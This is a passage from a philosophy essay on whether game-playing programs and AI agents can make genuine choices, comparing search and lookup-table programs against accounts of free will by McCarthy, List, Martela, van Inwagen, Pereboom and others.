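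The search program contains an open theory of this kind, since it lists the legal moves and updates its board for each. The table program stores only the moves it makes. McCarthy thinks most animal behaviour and much human behaviour is more like the table program's. In his sense, a person acts freely when they weigh the risk of a scratched eye before deciding whether to push through some bushes, but not when they blink to protect the eye. Practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response. A woman who has learned noughts and crosses by heart plays much as the table program does, yet we would normally say she chose her moves, perhaps partly because she could go back to working them out if the rules changed.

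Chess programs mix the two methods. Ken Thompson built programs that look up their moves when five or fewer pieces remain, but McCarthy thought a table for the whole game was infeasible and conjectured that every successful chess program must compare alternatives. A network that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 is a borderline case, because it compares moves without working out how the game would continue. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, which is enough for grandmaster strength at fast chess. McCarthy considered a version of his theory in which agents prefer one action to another directly, but he was doubtful about it because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

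His theory leaves out praise and blame, and doesn't require the agent to know that it has choices. He also says that readers whose philosophy doesn't allow them to call this real free will can call it imitation free will. A critic could therefore accept both of his stages and still deny that the search program chooses.

### A copy of the world for each action

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) also defines agency by what happens inside the agent. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain. The exercise she gets from walking to work has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of −10. The expected utility of walking is therefore 0.8 ×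 (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher.

According to Adlam and colleagues, deliberation requires the agent to make a copy of its world-model for each action. The search program needs only one board in memory. It plays a move on that board, records the score, takes the move back and tries the next. Adlam and colleagues would still count this as copying, because the program starts from the same position each time and keeps each result.

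An ordinary computer meets the requirement easily because it can readily copy information. The requirement is harder to meet in a system that is quantum throughout, because the no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. Such a system could turn one state directly into an action, somewhat as the table program does. But if it calculated the result of one action and then reversed the calculation to try another, it would erase the first result. Adlam and colleagues prove that even a supply of ready-made copies wouldn't be enough, because no quantum operation can reliably compare the results and carry out the better action.

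In the quantum case, comparing options is sharply and physically different from going straight to an action, but Adlam and colleagues accept that on ordinary computers the difference is a matter of degree. They argue that a table would be too large for any realistic environment, which fits the proofs that capable agents contain models. They take no position on determinism, but their result is a problem for attempts to explain free choice by quantum effects in the brain, because comparing options needs information that the brain can copy.

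### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will:

- Intentional agency: the agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have acted in the same way.

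List decides whether something meets these conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour well. If we do, he treats that as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists of, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

Determinism seems to rule out the second condition. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. On an empty board, the search program scores all nine squares 0, because good play by both sides leads to a draw. Suppose we change the program so that it breaks this tie by reading the last digit of the computer's clock.

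| Agent-level state | Physical state | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Empty board, aims to win, all squares score 0 | The clock's last digit is even | Top left |
| Empty board, aims to win, all squares score 0 | The clock's last digit is odd | Top right |

Each physical state leads to exactly one move. But both rows have the same agent-level state, which is compatible with either move. In List's terms, the program is deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the level of agency.

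On the board where X could win, the agent-level state includes three different scores and a rule to play the highest, so only one move is possible even at that level. The program would have alternatives only when it had no reason to prefer one of them, which isn't the freedom most people want.

List might answer with the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told the church authorities that he could do no other than stand by his criticism. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. On this view, a person's values explain her choice without making the alternatives impossible. This is plausible for people, because we know of no exact rule for deriving their actions from their values. It is harder to apply to a program that always plays the move with the highest score.

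List thinks it would be an over-interpretation to attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple program such as a chess computer. His reason is that, although we can describe the chess computer as an agent that considers its moves and picks the best, we can also describe it without mentioning agency or choice, as a function that takes each position to the next.

This argument works better for noughts and crosses than for chess. The table program's list is such a description of the search program, and it never mentions winning. Nobody could write out the list for chess, so in practice we would have to describe the function as "the move with the highest score". In a note, List acknowledges that a description like that may not have removed the choice. In either game, the search program scores each move before it plays, whether or not an observer needs to mention the scores.

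Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) uses the same three conditions to argue that some existing systems have free will. He considers agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and the means to act. Such an agent sets its own goals, breaks them into plans, and adjusts its tactics when it sees the results. Martela attributes "functional free will" to it because this is how we would explain what we observe. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* describes his two examples, an agent called Voyager that plays the video game Minecraft and a fictional killer drone with the abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. An agent has the alternatives he requires if mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight give it several real options, even if those options are subject to causality.

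List broadly agrees, but he doesn't claim that current systems already have free will, and he avoids the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. An agent that writes one plan and revises it when it fails is adapting by trial and error, as the homeostat did, which falls short of McCarthy's standard. To meet that standard, it would have to represent several plans, predict their results, and act on the comparison. Watching it play Minecraft may not show whether it does this. The fictional drone illustrates the three conditions, but it can't show that any real machine meets them.

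### If the past and the laws fix every move

In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. The best-known argument against their view is the consequence argument, whose standard form Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither the past nor the laws are up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either. *The Consequence Argument* calls the core idea a "transfer of powerlessness".

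The argument has a formal version. Let N p mean that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. Let P describe the world in the distant past, let L be the laws of nature, and let D be the statement that somebody performs a certain act. The argument uses a rule called beta, which infers N q from N p and N(p → q).

1. If determinism is true, it is a necessary truth that P and L together imply D. Nobody has a choice about necessary truths, so N(P → (L → D)).
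2. Nobody has a choice about the distant past, so N P.
3. By beta, N(L → D).
4. Nobody has a choice about the laws, so N L.
5. By beta, N D.

*How to Make Beta Better* explains that van Inwagen had to revise his interpretation of N because of a counterexample by Thomas McKay and David Johnson. In it, a woman could have tossed a coin but didn't. She had no choice about the coin not landing heads, because she couldn't have made it land heads. The same is true of tails. But she did have a choice about whether it landed neither way, because she could have tossed it. Beta, combined with the principle that nobody has a choice about necessary truths, implies that she had no choice about this either, so beta is invalid.

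The usual repair is to read N p as meaning that nobody could have done anything that might have made p false. The woman could have done something that might have made the coin land heads, so the counterexample no longer works. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* argues that this reading makes the argument valid but weakens it, because its premises are now stronger claims. The paper shows that only one of the two premises needs the stronger reading.

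Since the logic can be repaired, compatibilists usually object to a premise, and the two-part automaton shows how they can. Let P be the starting state, a = 0, and let the laws include part 1's own rule, which is to send a 2 when a = 0. In McCarthy and Hayes's sense of "can", part 1 can send a 1, and if it did, that rule would be false. So in this sense, the premise that part 1 has no choice about the laws fails for its own rule, though it still holds for part 2's rule.

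The philosopher David Lewis gave a related answer for people in 1981. Nobody can break a law of nature, but a person may be able to do something such that, if she did it, some actual law would not have held. Lewis thought a compatibilist needs to claim only this second ability.

An incompatibilist will answer that cutting the wire changes the machine, and that the experimenter sends the 1, while part 1, as it is, cannot send it. The two sides can agree about everything the machine will do and everything that would happen with the wire cut, but they disagree about whether to keep the agent's workings fixed when we ask what it could have done.

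When an agent is deciding what to do, it makes sense not to hold the workings that produce its decision fixed. An agent that treated its decision as already settled might reason like the one that took the $5. But it is much less clear why we may ignore those workings when we ask whether the program's move was ultimately up to it.

### Are the alternatives only our ignorance?

Anyone who can see the computer's clock knows which corner the modified search program will take. A natural objection is that its agent-level alternatives reflect only gaps in our knowledge.

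One of McCarthy's examples seems to support the objection. A superhuman Martian could predict a chess program's move by following the electronics. Someone with less computing power could run the program on another computer. An ordinary chess player may be able to say only that all but two moves would be disastrous and that the program will make one of those two. McCarthy calls the player's model a non-deterministic approximation to the program, and it leaves two moves open because the player can't work out which one the program will make.

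List's alternatives differ somewhat, because the agent-level state leaves out the clock regardless of what an observer knows. Someone who knows the digit still finds the same board, aim and scores in both rows of the table. List adds that we can't explain what people do without describing them as choosing between alternatives. He takes this as evidence that the alternatives are real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. This is a fair answer to the charge that the alternatives exist only for an ignorant observer. But an incompatibilist can accept that a coarse description leaves both corners open and still point out that the clock already determines which one the program plays.

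The objection that options seem open only because of ignorance has less force against McCarthy and Hayes's sense of "can". A Martian who knew everything about the two-part automaton would still agree that a 1 on the cut wire would put part 2 in state 1. Limits on self-prediction may explain why an agent treats its options as open while it deliberates, but what would follow from each option doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

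### An agent whose reasons somebody else arranged

The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue against compatibilism. In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills a man for selfish reasons after weighing the advantages and disadvantages, and he satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions for free action. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to reason that way as a child. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

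Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, explains that the responsibility at stake is responsibility in the "basic desert" sense. A person is responsible in this sense if she deserves praise or blame regardless of whether praising or blaming her would do any good. Pereboom could accept that blaming Plum might deter other people. McCarthy similarly says that one might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same.

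Some compatibilists reply that the cases differ in a relevant way. In the first, for example, much depends on what the neuroscientists do. If they override Plum's reasoning, he doesn't meet the compatibilist conditions after all. If they only produce reasoning he might have gone through anyway, it is less obvious that he isn't responsible. Other compatibilists accept that the cases are alike but work backward from the fourth. They hold the ordinary Plum of that case responsible and conclude that he is responsible in the others too. This is consistent, but the first case makes it hard to accept.

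A game program is roughly like Plum in the second case, because a programmer gave it its objective. If somebody reverses the sign of the search program's scores, it plays in the bottom right and loses. The program is no more to blame for this than Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot was for pointing to the wrong button. But it still scores three moves, and the scores determine which one it makes. Plum also compares killing with not killing in every case. So neither Pereboom's argument nor the older objection that a machine's purposes belong to its designer gives a reason to deny that a manipulated agent selects among its options.

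### Would real chance help?

If an agent needs more than one possible future in order to choose, those futures may have to be physically possible. In the thesis *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that modern physics doesn't support the view that past conditions fix our choices. Potter describes a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically open to the agent, and the agent has enough control to choose between them, so its choices are "neither pre-determined nor lucky".

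Luck is the main worry about any such view. According to Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012), van Inwagen called this worry the Mind argument, after the journal in which versions of it often appeared. The argument is that if an act happens by chance, the agent can't control it and so can't have performed it freely. Those who accept this argument conclude that free will requires determinism.

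Suppose we connect the search program to a Geiger counter, whose clicks are unpredictable even in principle. If the program uses the clicks only to break ties, its opening move is not determined in advance, but the program has no more control over the move than when it read the clock. If it uses the clicks to make one move in ten at random, it has more possible futures but less control, because on the board where X can win it will play the losing square about 3 percent of the time, whatever that square's score.

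The philosopher Robert Kane has a reply for harder decisions. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees somebody being attacked. She has reasons to stop and reasons to go on, and the conflict in her brain could end either way. Whichever she does, she will do it for her own reasons, so it won't be an accident as a twitch is.

This shows that an undetermined act can have a reason. It doesn't explain why the businesswoman stopped rather than going on, since her reasons were the same in either case. The program with the Geiger counter also has a reason for taking either corner, because both lead to at least a draw. Potter devotes a chapter to this and other forms of the luck objection. Answering the objection requires finding something that the businesswoman contributes beyond her reasons and the chance event, and that the program lacks.

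### Three meanings of "genuine choice"

"Genuine choice" can mean a selection among options that the agent represents, an act that the agent could have avoided, or an act for which the agent is morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns that whether determinism is compatible with free will and whether it is compatible with moral responsibility are different questions, and notes that many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a view about responsibility. Levy follows this usage and defines free will as the control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which on his account requires both free will and a capacity for moral thinking.

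The second meaning needs a further division, because the ability to do otherwise depends on what we keep fixed.

| Meaning | Search program | Table program |
|---|---|---|
| It selects among options it represents | Yes | No |
| It could have done otherwise if only its output had been different | Yes | Yes |
| It could have done otherwise with everything before the act unchanged | No | No |
| It deserves praise or blame | No | No |

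McCarthy's two stages and the copying requirement of Adlam and colleagues concern the first row, the only one where the programs differ. A deterministic program can qualify there if it compares options and the comparison determines its move. McCarthy and Hayes's "can" belongs to the second row. The consequence argument and the demand for openness in nature concern the third, and they would count equally against a person in a deterministic world. List's agent-level alternatives fall between the second and third rows, since he keeps the agent-level state fixed but lets the physical state vary. Pereboom's argument concerns the last row. The consequence argument also applies to that row if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, which some philosophers deny.

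Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour one meaning. Levy describes an experiment in which people imagined a supercomputer that could predict every action perfectly. A strong majority judged that someone who robbed a bank in that world had acted freely and deserved blame. In another experiment, 86 percent said nobody in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible, but when a different group read about a man in that universe who had murdered his family, 72 percent held him responsible.

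One explanation is that people sometimes take determinism to mean that our thoughts make no difference to what we do. Most participants judged the people in a story free and responsible when mental states caused their decisions, but fewer than 20 percent did when neural events caused them. The search program can't be unfree for that reason, since its scores do determine its move. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because many participants also judged that people in a deterministic world could have acted differently, which suggests that they hadn't fully accepted the story.

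The first and last meanings are connected, though an agent can satisfy one without the other. McCarthy points out that an old legal test for insanity was whether the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts. A man who can't represent what will follow from firing a gun can't compare firing it with putting it down, and that is a reason not to blame him. The search program represents the consequences of its moves, but only as a win, a draw or a loss. It doesn't represent what losing would mean to the other player.
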